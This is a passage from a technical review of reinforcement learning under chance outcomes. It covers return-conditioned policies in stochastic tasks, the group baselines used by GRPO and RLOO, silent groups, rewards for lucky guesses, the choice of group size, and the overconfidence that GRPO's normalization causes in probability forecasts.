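1. A network sorts the attempts into clusters. Its training rewards it when the cluster helps a second network predict the agent's actions and penalizes it when the cluster helps a third network predict what the world does next. The clusters should then reflect how the agent behaved and carry no trace of whether it was lucky.
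2. Another network learns the average return of each cluster.
3. A return-conditioned policy trains on these averages in place of the actual returns.

In the gambling environment, a good clustering groups attempts by action, whether they won or lost. The losing gambles then lower the average for the winning ones, so only the sure action has a label of 1.

Paster and colleagues compared ESPER with Decision Transformer and with Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), a method that estimates the value of actions instead of copying them. Besides the gambling task, they used two games with random elements. In Connect Four, the opponent plays perfectly except that it fails to block the rightmost column 20% of the time. Half the data come from a nearly optimal player and half from one that puts every piece in that column. In a shortened version of the sliding puzzle 2048, where new tiles appear at random,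 the agent earns 1 for building a 128 tile and 0 otherwise. The table gives each method's best average return over three training runs. The maximum possible return is 1 in every task.

| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The 0.80 for Connect Four is doubtful because the paper's text gives the return-conditioned agent's limit as 0.2, and a version with a simpler network scored 0.24. If the lower figures are right, copying quick wins against a careless opponent hurt performance far more than the table suggests. In 2048, Decision Transformer did no better with all 5 million steps of data than with 5% of them, as the theory predicts for an error not caused by a lack of data.

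ESPER needs a decent model of how the world responds, and it trains networks against each other, which is sensitive to settings. Yang and colleagues add that it ignores randomness in the rewards and gives the same label to quite different behaviours with the same average return, so the policy may blend them. Their alternative, Dichotomy of Control, conditions the policy on a learned summary of the future. This summary must carry no information about rewards or next situations beyond what the history and current action already provide. To choose actions, the method samples many summaries, estimates the expected return of each and conditions the policy on the one with the highest estimate. Yang and colleagues prove that, with perfect training, the policy obtains the predicted return. In their bandit with opposite success rates, the method found the better option at every tested value of $p$.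 On FrozenLake, a small grid where the agent often slips sideways, it outperformed Decision Transformer when the data came from poor play, but the two performed about equally well with nearly expert data.

### Where copying is safe

The problem does not arise in a deterministic environment, because repeating the actions of a successful attempt repeats the success. Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that a return-conditioned policy is then optimal if the requested return is the highest achievable and the data include attempts that reached it. A little randomness is enough to break this guarantee. In one of their examples, the policy chooses between a sure payoff of $1-\epsilon$ and a gamble that pays 1 with probability $\epsilon$ and 0 otherwise. If $\epsilon$ is 1%, a policy asked for a return of 1 chooses the gamble every time and averages 0.01 instead of 0.99.

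The requirement about the data can be hard to meet even when the task has no randomness. Copying works with whole attempts, so it generally can't join the good first half of one to the good second half of another. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a deterministic task in which the number of attempts copying needs grows as $10^{H/2}$ with the number of steps $H$, reaching about ten billion for 20 steps. On most of the standard robotics data sets they tried, methods that estimate values step by step did better than copying.

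The other safe case is a one-step decision with a binary outcome, if the learner collects fresh data each round and keeps enough successes. Success is then both the test for which attempts to copy and the objective, so a gamble can't pass the test more often than a better option does.

A language model that writes an answer without outside help is also in a deterministic environment, although filtering for correct answers still keeps some lucky guesses. An agent that calls tools can meet random faults, such as those Sakib simulated, and filtering for success then makes these faults rarer in the training data than in use. Suppose a tool fails in 30% of episodes, and the agent succeeds in 20% of those and in 80% of the rest. Only about 10% of the successes contain a fault, so the model gets little practice at handling a problem it will meet in 30% of episodes.

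An agent can also learn from luck through written memory, without any change to the model's parameters. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested 11 language models on 256 invented tasks, each offering two tools with recorded past success rates. A model wrote a lesson from one earlier run, and a fresh session of the same model then read the record and the lesson before choosing a tool. When the lesson came from a chance failure of the better tool, the models chose the worse one 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% when an irrelevant note replaced the lesson. Lessons from a lucky success of the worse tool had no comparable effect, although Nakayashiki cautions that this doesn't prove them harmless. The harm from unlucky failures was much smaller when the record stated that failures were independent. The rate of choosing the worse tool also fell, to 7.5%, when the instructions for writing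 lessons required the model to judge the decision only by what was known beforehand.

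## Baselines computed from a few rollouts

For a language model, estimating the value with a critic means training and storing a second large network. Many systems instead let the policy attempt each prompt several times and use the average reward as the baseline. Rollouts take a lot of compute, so the number of attempts per prompt is small, often 16 or fewer, and the average depends partly on luck.

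Suppose each rollout gets its own independent reward, as when a checker correctly marks each answer to a math problem. The average behaves very differently when one outcome, such as an election result, decides the reward of the whole group. From here on, $G$ is the number of rollouts in the group instead of the return, which equals the reward $r$.

### Three formulas

Let $\mu$ be the mean reward of the group and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. The simplest method estimates the advantage of rollout $i$ as its reward minus $\mu$. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) subtracts the mean of the other rollouts,

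$$b_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \ne i} r_j,$$

and GRPO subtracts $\mu$ and then divides by $\sigma$. The last two columns show the estimates for a group of eight rollouts with two successes.

| Method | Advantage estimate | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-only | $r_i - \mu$ | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| RLOO | $r_i - b_i$ | +0.86 | −0.29 |
| GRPO | $(r_i - \mu)/\sigma$ | +1.73 | −0.58 |

An unbiased gradient needs a baseline that doesn't depend on the action, and $\mu$ violates this condition because it includes the reward of the rollout it is compared with. The violation turns out to be harmless. As Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show, the first two estimates always differ by the same factor:

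$$r_i - \mu = \frac{G-1}{G}\,(r_i - b_i).$$

The RLOO baseline does not depend on rollout $i$, so the average RLOO step is exactly the policy gradient. The average mean-only step is therefore $(G-1)/G$ of the policy gradient, or seven eighths of it with eight rollouts. It points in the same direction, so a slightly higher learning rate makes up for the difference.

Estimating the value still adds noise. In the two-option example, a learner starting at 50/50 needed about 98 episodes for the average step to equal one standard error with the true value as its baseline, and 219 with no baseline. With RLOO, it needs about 198 episodes in groups of two and 112 in groups of eight. Groups of eight therefore get most of the noise reduction that the true value would provide, while groups of two get little of it.

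*Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) measured the same effect in a language model with 0.5 billion parameters on 500 arithmetic questions. It compared gradient estimates that used no baseline, the group mean, or the true value. The group mean gave a much smaller error than no baseline at every group size from 4 to 64. With eight rollouts, its error was already close to the error with the true value, and with 32 or more the two were almost the same.

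### Silent groups

If all rollouts in a group succeed or all fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage estimate is zero. (GRPO adds a tiny number to $\sigma$ to avoid dividing by zero.) Such a *silent group* costs as much compute as any other but doesn't move the policy. If the policy solves the prompt with probability $p$, the probability of a silent group is

$$p^G + (1-p)^G.$$

With eight rollouts this is less than 1% at $p = 0.5$, 43% at $p = 0.1$ and 92% at $p = 0.01$.

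Real training sets contain many very easy and very hard prompts. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems for which another team had recorded how often Llama-3.1-8B succeeded in 64 attempts at each. By the formula, 44% of groups of eight would be silent. Drawing groups of eight directly from the recorded attempts gave 43%. Even groups of 64 would be silent 17% of the time.

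Bay and Yearick call 11.2% of the problems "silent" at any group size, because the model solved them in all 64 attempts or in none. This claim is too strong for at least some of those problems, since a model with a 1% chance of solving a problem fails 64 times in a row about half the time.

DAPO, a GRPO variant, discards groups whose rollouts all receive the same reward and samples new prompts until the batch is full. This avoids updates that would do nothing, but it also changes which groups the model trains on.

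### Are the advantages biased?

A hard prompt produces a non-silent group only if at least one rollout succeeds, so hard prompts look easier than they are among the groups that move the policy. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*. For a reward of 0 or 1, they compare the mean-only estimate $\hat A_i = r_i - \mu$ with the true advantage $A_i = r_i - p$. Over non-silent groups, the average error $\mathbb{E}[\hat A_i - A_i]$ is negative if $p < 1/2$, zero if $p = 1/2$ and positive if $p > 1/2$. If $p$ is below $1/G$, the estimate is too low in every non-silent group, because the group's mean is at least $1/G$.

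The error is largest in small groups. With two rollouts and $p = 0.1$, a non-silent group has one success and one failure, so its mean is always 0.5 and the error is always −0.4. The success gets an advantage of 0.5 instead of 0.9, and the failure gets −0.5 instead of −0.1. With eight rollouts, the average error shrinks to about −0.08.

Yang and colleagues conclude that training learns too little from correct answers to hard prompts and penalizes wrong answers to easy prompts too lightly. But they also state that the estimate is unbiased when silent groups are included. The example with two rollouts shows how the errors cancel:

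| Group | Probability | Error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| One success, one failure | 18% | −0.4 |
| Both fail | 81% | +0.1 |
| Both succeed | 1% | −0.9 |

The average error is −0.072 + 0.081 − 0.009 = 0.

The conditional error is also a poor guide to the size of the update. In the non-silent groups, a success gets only five ninths of its proper advantage, but half of the rollouts are successes instead of a tenth. The average mean-only step in these groups is 2.8 times the policy gradient for the prompt. Hard prompts therefore move the policy too much if the system discards silent groups. If it keeps those groups in the batch as zeros, the average step is the right size, up to the constant $(G-1)/G$.

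Yang and colleagues propose a correction that tracks the model's success rate across batches, then gives more weight to prompts that are hard by that standard and less to easy ones. They report higher scores on five math benchmarks when they add it to GRPO and several variants. Giving hard prompts more weight also changes what the training optimizes, and that change alone may explain the gains, so they don't show that the original gradient was biased.

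### What changes is the weight of each prompt

The effect of discarding silent groups follows from one line of algebra. Let $\hat g$ be the RLOO step from one group. Its average over all groups is $\nabla p$, the direction that raises the probability of solving the prompt. Silent groups contribute nothing to this average, so the others must account for all of it:

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat g \mid \text{not silent}] = \frac{\nabla p}{1 - p^G - (1-p)^G}.$$

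The denominator is a single number, so discarding silent groups lengthens the prompt's expected gradient without turning it.

Dividing by the standard deviation has a similar effect when rewards are 0 or 1. Suppose $k$ of the $G$ rollouts succeed. Let $\bar s_+$ be the average of $\nabla \ln \pi$ over the successes and $\bar s_-$ the average over the failures. Bay and Yearick prove that the GRPO step from the group is exactly

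$$\sigma\,(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-), \qquad \sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}.$$

The mean-only step is the same with $\sigma^2$ in place of $\sigma$. GRPO divides that step by the standard deviation $\sigma$, which leaves a step proportional to $\sigma$.

The expected direction is the same for every mixed group. On average $\bar s_+$ is $\nabla p/p$ and $\bar s_-$ is $-\nabla p/(1-p)$, whatever the value of $k$, so the difference averages $\nabla p/(p(1-p))$. The expected GRPO step for a prompt is therefore

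$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma]}{p(1-p)}\,\nabla p.$$

In large groups, $\sigma$ approaches $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which leaves $\nabla p/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. This is the gradient of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, so GRPO with large groups maximizes the average of that function over prompts instead of the average success rate. Raising a prompt's success rate by one percentage point counts 2.3 times as much at 5% as at 50%.

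The effect is weaker in the small groups that most systems use. For groups of eight rollouts, the table gives the weight of a prompt relative to one that the policy solves half the time. Prompts with success rates of 90% and 95% get the same weights as those with 10% and 5%, respectively.

| Method | $p$ = 50% | $p$ = 10% | $p$ = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-only or RLOO | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The same, silent groups replaced | 1 | 1.74 | 2.95 |
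| GRPO | 1 | 1.25 | 1.33 |
| GRPO, silent groups replaced | 1 | 2.19 | 3.93 |

At this group size, replacing silent groups changes the weights more than dividing by the standard deviation does.

The weights matter because a language model uses the same parameters for every prompt. Each prompt's expected gradient keeps its direction, but the sum over prompts can change direction if some of the gradients conflict. The argument also assumes only two possible rewards. If rewards vary in size, a group with an exceptionally large reward has a large $\sigma$, so dividing by $\sigma$ tends to shrink exceptionally large rewards more than typical ones.

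Bay and Yearick simulated the consequences with 6,000 artificial prompts whose starting success rates followed Big-Math. After 150 steps with groups of eight, the quarter of prompts that were hardest at the start averaged a success rate of 99% under GRPO and 88% under the mean-only method. DAPO, which replaces groups whose rollouts all received the same reward, raised that rate fastest but needed 3.5 times as many rollouts. Each prompt had its own parameter, so the simulation can't show what happens when prompts compete, or whether solving the hardest ones helps with new problems.

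### Lucky guesses

Hard prompts are also where a correct answer is most likely to be a guess. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, point out that GRPO's advantage for a success depends only on the number of successes and failures in the group:

$$\hat A_+ = \sqrt{\frac{G-k}{k}}.$$

When rewards are normalized by the group's mean and standard deviation, a lone correct rollout among 16 gets an advantage of $\sqrt{15} \approx 3.87$, compared with 1 for a correct rollout in an evenly split group. The advantage is the same whether the model solved the problem or picked the right letter by chance. On a question with four options, a random guess is correct a quarter of the time. If the model works out the answer in 10% of its attempts and guesses in the rest, only about 31% of its correct answers come from reasoning.

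Guessing still loses in the long run if reasoning succeeds more often. Suppose half the rollouts reason, with a success rate of 60%, and half guess among four options. The value is 0.425, so reasoning has an advantage of +0.175 and guessing one of −0.175. The wrong guesses outweigh the lucky ones on average, and GRPO's rescaling doesn't change the direction of that average. In a single group, however, a lucky guess may be the only success. And if the model can't solve the problem at all, guessing has a higher expected reward than a failed derivation that ends in none of the options, so more rollouts won't discourage it.

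Wang and colleagues argue that the problem extends to ordinary math questions. In MATH-7.5K, a widely used training set of about 7,500 competition problems, they classify 55.95% of the answers as *bounded*, meaning that they come from a limited set of candidates. Nearly half of all the answers are whole numbers between −100 and 100. Guessing is still harder than these percentages might suggest. They estimate that a random guess is right 4.76% of the time for whole numbers from −10 to 10 and 0.5% of the time for the others between −100 and 100. Averaged over the whole training set, the chance is about 1.5%.

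They also say that guessing uniformly among the ten most common answers would score 20.6%. This can't be right if always answering "2", their best example, scores only 2.69%. The 20.6% appears to be the combined share of all ten answers, in which case guessing uniformly among them would score about 2%.

Their alternative, SignBalance, gives every correct rollout the same advantage $c$, even if it is the only correct one in its group. Every wrong rollout gets $-c\,k/(G-k)$, so the advantages in a group sum to zero. They trained small Qwen2.5 language models on math and a larger one to answer questions with a search engine. The table compares average scores across six or eight benchmarks.

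| Setting | SignBalance | GRPO | Best rival method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math, 0.5 billion parameters | 36.61 | 34.24 | 36.27 (DAPO) |
| Math, 3 billion parameters | 43.78 | 42.80 | 43.18 (BNPO) |
| Search, 7 billion parameters | 37.80 | not listed | 36.44 (StepSearch) |

In math, SignBalance beats GRPO by 2.4 points and 1 point, but it beats the best rival by only 0.3 and 0.6. Its gain in search is 1.4 points. On the four tests with bounded answers, where it should help most, the smallest model averages 43.1 with SignBalance and 42.8 with DAPO, which still gives rare successes extra weight. DAPO scores higher on two of the four tests and ties on a third.

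Some of the larger differences also come from very few questions. Every reported score on the SAT math test is a multiple of 1/64, so the 6.3-point gain over GRPO probably reflects four more correct answers. The mechanism is plausible, but these results don't establish how much harm it does.

### How many rollouts per prompt

With a fixed budget of rollouts, larger groups give a better baseline but leave room for fewer prompts. Zhou and colleagues analyse the tradeoff by writing the RLOO gradient as an average over all pairs of rollouts. Each pair contributes

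$$\tfrac12\,\big(\nabla\ln\pi(y_i) - \nabla\ln\pi(y_j)\big)\,(r_i - r_j),$$

where $y_i$ and $y_j$ are the two responses. A pair with equal rewards contributes nothing, and any other pair moves the policy towards the better response. Statisticians call an average of this form a *U-statistic* and have known how to calculate its error since the 1940s.

Gong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning*, give the exact result. With $B$ prompts and $G$ rollouts for each, the mean squared error of the gradient is

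$$\frac{c_1}{B} + \frac{c_2}{BG} + \frac{c_3}{BG(G-1)}.$$

The first term comes from the choice of prompts, since each prompt has a different gradient. The second is the noise that would remain if the learner knew the true values, and the third is the extra noise from estimating them. If the budget $N = BG$ is fixed, the error becomes

$$\frac{1}{N}\left(c_1 G + c_2 + \frac{c_3}{G-1}\right), \qquad\text{with its minimum at}\quad G^* = 1 + \sqrt{\frac{c_3}{c_1}}.$$

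The optimal group size does not depend on the total rollout budget, so a lab with twice as many rollouts should use twice as many prompts and keep the group size the same. The formula already accounts for silent groups, which provide no learning signal.

Zhou and colleagues, who had derived nearly the same optimum, tested it with group sizes from 4 to 128. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model five times at each group size, using 1,024 rollouts per training step. Groups of 32 had the highest average accuracy at every checkpoint they examined except the first, but most of the differences were not statistically significant. On the harder MATH problems, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model once for each combination of group size and rollout budget. Groups of 64 did best with 1,024 and 2,048 rollouts per step, and groups of 128 did best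 with 4,096. At the largest budget, all six sizes scored between 76.7% and 77.6%, so one run per size is hardly enough to identify the best size.

The error formula explains why the optimum is so hard to find. If 32 is the true optimum, $c_3$ is 961 times $c_1$. Suppose also that $c_2$ is about equal to $c_3$, as it is in the two-option example. The error then depends on the group size as follows:

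| Group size | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error relative to the minimum | +88% | +26% | +8% | +2% | 0 | +2% | +7% |

Group size hardly matters between 8 and 128 rollouts. Even groups of two, most of which give no learning signal on hard prompts, increase the error by less than a factor of two.

Small groups can also be the better choice. The same formula gives groups of two and groups of 16 equal errors for the same total number of rollouts when $c_3$ is 15 times $c_1$. A lower ratio means that gradients differ more between prompts, and pairs then have the smaller error. Two rollouts per prompt can therefore work well in one experiment even if 32 is best in another. If the number of prompts is fixed instead of the total number of rollouts, larger groups always reduce the error, but they require more rollouts.

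Bay and Yearick give a different rule, which picks the smallest group for which GRPO's expected step reaches 95% of its large-group size. Hard prompts need much larger groups under this rule, with 69 rollouts at $p = 0.05$ compared with 11 at $p = 0.5$. RLOO has no such requirement, because its expected step is already correct with two rollouts.

A prompt doesn't have to get all its rollouts at once. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, held the total amount of training data constant and varied how often they reused each math problem. Reusing problems up to 25 times gave about the same test performance as using new ones, but 100 repetitions led to overfitting. Training on a prompt several times with small groups of rollouts can therefore replace training on it once with a large group, with the advantage that later rollouts come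 from the improved policy.

Because $c_1$ and $c_3$ depend on the current policy as well as the data, the best group size can change during training. Gong and colleagues estimate the ratio from a separate pilot sample at the start, at steps 25 and 50, and every 50 steps after that, and adjust the group size to match. These estimates are also affected by luck, and when $c_1$ is small, a slight error in it can make the estimated ratio very large. Their method therefore penalizes group sizes whose estimated error is uncertain. They report better results than with fixed group sizes on math and programming tasks, with a modest increase in training time.

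### Using other prompts to improve the baseline

The mean of a few rollouts is a noisy estimate, but the learner also knows how well the policy does on the other prompts in the batch. If three other rollouts all fail on a prompt and the average success rate in the batch is 50%, the prompt is probably hard, but its true success rate is unlikely to be exactly zero. Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Variance*, therefore use a *shrinkage baseline*, which moves the RLOO baseline part of the way towards the mean of the other prompts:

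$$b = (1-\lambda)\,b_i + \lambda\,\bar r_{\text{other prompts}}.$$

The best $\lambda$ depends on two quantities. One is $v$, the average variance of the RLOO baseline around the prompt's true value, and the other is $s$, the variance of the true values across prompts. With $n$ prompts in the batch,

$$\lambda^* = \frac{n-1}{n}\cdot\frac{v}{s+v}.$$

The baseline should be based mostly on the batch when prompts have similar success rates, and mostly on the prompt's own rollouts when the rates differ a lot. For example, in a batch of 64 prompts with success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best $\lambda$ (the weight on the batch average) is about 0.39 with four rollouts per prompt and 0.12 with 16.

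The shrinkage baseline is a biased estimate of the prompt's value, but the policy gradient remains unbiased because the baseline doesn't depend on the response it is compared with. Zeng and colleagues ensure this by leaving the rollout's own reward out of both means and estimating $\lambda$ from the other prompts only. In their experiments with four rollouts per prompt, the shrinkage baseline reduced the gradient's variance and gave better math results than RLOO. Shrinkage can reduce only the $c_3$ term, since even a perfect baseline leaves the noise in $c_2$. In the example with evenly spread success rates, it cuts the baseline's squared error by about 40% with four rollouts, but only about 12% with 16.

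## Many attempts scored against one random outcome

When a language model makes several forecasts of the same election or laboratory result, a surprising outcome makes all the good forecasts score badly at once. The outcome doesn't have to be random for this to happen. Biology may fully determine an experiment's result, but a model that can't work it out from the prompt has the same problem as when it forecasts a coin toss.

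### Rewarding an honest probability

A reward of 1 for naming the correct outcome teaches a model only which outcome is more likely. To learn how likely it is, the model has to state a probability $c$, and the expected reward has to be highest when $c$ equals the true probability $q$. Some natural rewards don't meet this condition. Suppose the reward is the probability the model gave to whatever happened, so $c$ if the event occurs and $1-c$ if it doesn't. With $q = 0.7$, the expected reward is $0.7c + 0.3(1-c) = 0.3 + 0.4c$, which is highest at $c = 1$, so the model learns to claim certainty.

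A reward is a *strictly proper scoring rule* if its expected value is highest when the model states the true probability, and lower for any other statement. Let $y$ be 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. The *log score* is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, $\ln c$ or $\ln(1-c)$. Its expected value changes with $c$ at the rate

$$\frac{q}{c} - \frac{1-q}{1-c},$$

which is positive below $c = q$, zero there and negative above. The *Brier score*, as a reward, is $-(y-c)^2$, and its expected value is

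$$-q(1-q) - (c-q)^2.$$

The term $q(1-q)$ is the penalty due to the outcome's randomness, which no forecast can avoid, and $(c-q)^2$ is the penalty for stating the wrong probability.

Small details of the code can break this property. The log score is minus infinity when an event happens that the model called impossible, so training code often replaces very small probabilities with a minimum such as 0.001. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *ALPHABET* that this makes the score improper. If an event's true probability is 0.0005, a model scores slightly better on average by reporting 0 than by reporting 0.0005.

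### The noise that more rollouts leave behind

Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.7, and the policy states 0.7 in half its rollouts and 0.9 in the other half. The Brier scores are:

| Result | Probability | Score for stating 0.7 | Score for stating 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The event happens | 70% | −0.09 | −0.01 |
| It doesn't happen | 30% | −0.49 | −0.81 |
| Average | | −0.21 | −0.25 |

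The honest forecast scores better on average, but it scores worse than 0.9 whenever the event happens. A thousand rollouts on one such question would usually show very precisely that 0.9 scored better.

The variance of the gradient therefore has two parts. If $\hat g$ is the RLOO step from one question, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat g) = \mathbb{E}_y\big(\mathrm{Var}[\hat g \mid y]\big) + \mathrm{Var}_y\big(\mathbb{E}[\hat g \mid y]\big).$$

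The first term is the noise from sampling the policy's forecasts, and it shrinks as the number of rollouts per question grows. The second is the noise from each question's single random outcome, and it doesn't depend on the number of rollouts. Both terms are inversely proportional to the number of questions, provided the questions have independent outcomes.

For the two forecasts, let $\theta$ control the probability of stating 0.7, as it did for the sound option. With unlimited rollouts, the step is −0.02 if the event happens and +0.08 if it doesn't, so it averages +0.01 towards honesty, with a variance of 0.0021. The last column gives the number of questions at which the average step equals one standard error.

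| Rollouts per question | Variance from sampling | Variance from the outcome | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.00220 | 0.00210 | 43 |
| 4 | 0.00037 | 0.00210 | 25 |
| 8 | 0.00008 | 0.00210 | 22 |
| 16 | 0.00002 | 0.00210 | 21 |

Doubling the group from 8 to 16 rollouts doubles the compute per question and reduces the number of questions needed by only about one in 22. Pairs need far fewer rollouts in total, 86 compared with about 340 for groups of 16. In the error formula for group size, the randomness of the outcome adds to $c_1$, the term that only more prompts can reduce, so the best group size is smaller than it would be for math problems. But resolved questions are often scarcer than computing time, and a lab that has used all its questions can still reduce the sampling noise with more rollouts. Another pass through the same questions produces new forecasts but scores them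 against the same outcomes.

Kingma, Salimans and Welling (2015), in *Variational Dropout and the Local Reparameterization Trick*, met the same algebra in a different problem, where all the examples in a batch shared one random draw of a network's weights. For $M$ examples, the variance of the average is

$$\frac{1}{M}\mathrm{Var} + \frac{M-1}{M}\mathrm{Cov},$$

and the covariance part, which comes from the shared draw, doesn't fall with $M$. Their remedy was to give each example its own noise, which for forecasts would take a simulator.

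Subtracting the group mean removes some of the shared luck. When the event doesn't happen, every score drops, and the subtraction takes out the common drop. A baseline set before the outcome couldn't do this. The average step is still correct because the forecasts don't influence the event. But the subtraction can't remove the differences between the forecasts' scores, and the sign of those differences depends on the outcome.

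Levy (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, tried to measure how much it hurts training to score forecasts against a single random outcome. He took grade-school math problems with answers between 25 and 75 and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on three versions. One rewarded the true answer. Another treated the answer as a probability and replaced it with a single random draw, so an answer of 60 became 100 with 60% probability and 0 otherwise. A third rewarded only the correct format. He ran the randomized version with two sets of draws. One run ended up closer to training on the true answers, and the other closer to training on format alone. Levy concludes that the result depends on the particular draws, although two runs can't rule out ordinary variation between training runs. For real events, he preferred to score forecasts against prediction-market prices.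 This removes the random outcome from the reward, but the model then learns to match the market, including its mistakes.

### How dividing by the standard deviation rewards overconfidence

Noise from the world's draw averages out over enough questions. GRPO introduces an error that doesn't, because it divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation. When all rollouts share an outcome, that standard deviation depends on the outcome. Call it $\sigma_1$ if the event happens and $\sigma_0$ if it doesn't, and let $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ be the corresponding mean scores. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, show that in large groups the expected advantage of stating $c$ is approximately

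$$\frac{q}{\sigma_1}\big(S(c,1)-\mu_1\big) + \frac{1-q}{\sigma_0}\big(S(c,0)-\mu_0\big),$$

where $S$ is the scoring rule. The true advantage is the same expression without the two $\sigma$'s. The policy therefore learns as if the probability of the event were

$$\tilde q = \frac{q/\sigma_1}{q/\sigma_1 + (1-q)/\sigma_0}.$$

The division multiplies the odds of the event by $\sigma_0/\sigma_1$. If the true probability is 0.7 and $\sigma_0$ is twice $\sigma_1$, the odds rise from 7:3 to 14:3, and the best probability to state rises from 0.7 to 0.82.

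In a group split evenly between the two forecasts, the standard deviation of the scores is 0.04 if the event happens and 0.16 if it doesn't. Dividing by it gives the better-scoring forecast +1 and the other −1 in both cases. The 0.9 forecast scores better 70% of the time, so its average advantage is 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4, when without the division it would be −0.02. A proper score discourages overconfidence by penalizing a confident miss more than it rewards a confident hit, here four times as much. The division removes that difference, so the average advantage depends only on how often each forecast scores better.

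The error also feeds on itself. If the policy starts out spread evenly over all probabilities, $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_0$ are equal by symmetry and nothing is distorted. As training works, the forecasts cluster around some value $c$, and the symmetry disappears. For any smooth proper score, honesty is optimal when $q = c$, so the slope of the expected score must be zero there:

$$c\,S'(c,1) + (1-c)\,S'(c,0) = 0.$$

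The two slopes therefore differ in size by a factor of $c/(1-c)$. When the forecasts are tightly clustered, each standard deviation is proportional to the size of its slope, so $\sigma_0/\sigma_1$ is also about $c/(1-c)$. With $q = 0.7$ and forecasts clustered around two thirds, the ratio is 2 and the target is 0.82. Once the forecasts reach 0.82, the target rises to 0.92, then to 0.96, and the forecasts stop rising only at the highest probability the model can state. If the true probability is below 0.5, the forecasts instead fall to the lowest probability it can state.

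Bereket and Leskovec computed this drift numerically for the log score and found the same pattern with the Brier score. They suspected that the pattern holds for proper scores in general but didn't prove it. The argument from the slopes supports that conjecture, at least for tight clusters and large groups.

### Simulated categories and gene experiments

Bereket and Leskovec first tested the effect on 10,000 simulated questions in 20 categories. Each category had its own true probability, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and each question had one answer drawn with that probability. The model was a table that learned, for each category, how often to state each probability from 1% to 99%. The reward was the log score.

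They then trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model, on a large set of CRISPR experiments. The prompt named a gene to suppress and 15 marker genes that describe a trait of the cell, and the model had to state the probability that suppressing the gene strongly affects the trait. They scored four rollouts against each experimental result and tested the model on genes it hadn't seen suppressed in training.

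*Calibration error* is the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened. Accuracy measures only whether the stated probability was on the correct side of 50%.

| Method | Simulated: calibration error | Simulated: accuracy | CRISPR: calibration error | CRISPR: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.292 | 0.67 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.75 | 0.036 | 0.68 |
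| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.75 | 0.040 | 0.68 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.75 | 0.038 | 0.67 |

In the simulation, GRPO drove every category to 1% or 99%, as expected from the feedback argument. When true probabilities are spread evenly, their average distance from the nearer of 0 and 1 is 0.25, so an error of 0.239 is about as large as this kind of collapse can produce. Moving a forecast from 60% to 99% doesn't change accuracy, because both are on the same side of 50%. But a measure of how well the forecasts rank the questions fell from 0.82 to 0.75 in the simulation and from 0.72 to 0.69 in the CRISPR test.

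Clipping did not matter in the simulation. With ten updates per batch and a very tight clipping limit, GRPO's error was still 0.239, and the error of the other methods never exceeded 0.008.

The CRISPR result has two limits. Strong effects are rare in reality, but Bereket and Leskovec balanced the data so that half the questions had a strong effect, and the calibration figures hold only for that mixture. They also evaluated GRPO late in training to see where it would end up, although its validation score had started to fall early. Stopping earlier would have made GRPO look better. On the other hand, the effect was severe with groups of only four rollouts, even though the derivation assumes large groups.

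### Events with more than two outcomes

Ye and colleagues extend the analysis to questions with several possible outcomes, such as which candidate will win. Their system, AlphaBet, trains a language-model agent to search dated news articles and state a probability for every outcome. If $q_k$ is the true probability of outcome $k$ and $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of the scores when $k$ happens, dividing by $\sigma_k$ moves the target to a distribution proportional to $q_k/\sigma_k$ (ignoring the tiny constant that prevents division by zero). They prove that this sharpens the forecast whenever more likely outcomes have smaller standard deviations. Otherwise it may flatten the forecast or move probability between outcomes.

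Dividing by $\sigma_k$ can flatten a forecast. Suppose three outcomes have true probabilities of 45%, 35% and 20%. All rollouts give 20% to the third outcome and divide the remaining 80% slightly differently, close to the correct 45 and 35. Rollouts that lean towards the first outcome score better if it happens and worse if the second one does. They also score slightly worse if the third happens, because the Brier score for several outcomes adds up the squared errors, and a more uneven split has a larger sum of squares. This last effect is only a ninth as large as the gain when the first outcome happens. Without the division, the three effects cancel on average at the correct split, because the Brier score is proper. The division makes them all the same size. Training then pushes the first outcome's probability down on 55% of questions and up on 45%, and the forecast drifts to 40%, 40% and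 20%.

In the experiments, however, the distortion was overconfidence. Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 106 billion parameters, under the Brier score and under the log score, each with and without the division. When the log score was the reward, the model's Brier loss, where lower is better, was 0.779 with the division and 0.687 without it. The loss on the same benchmark was 0.731 before training, so training with the division made the model's forecasts worse.

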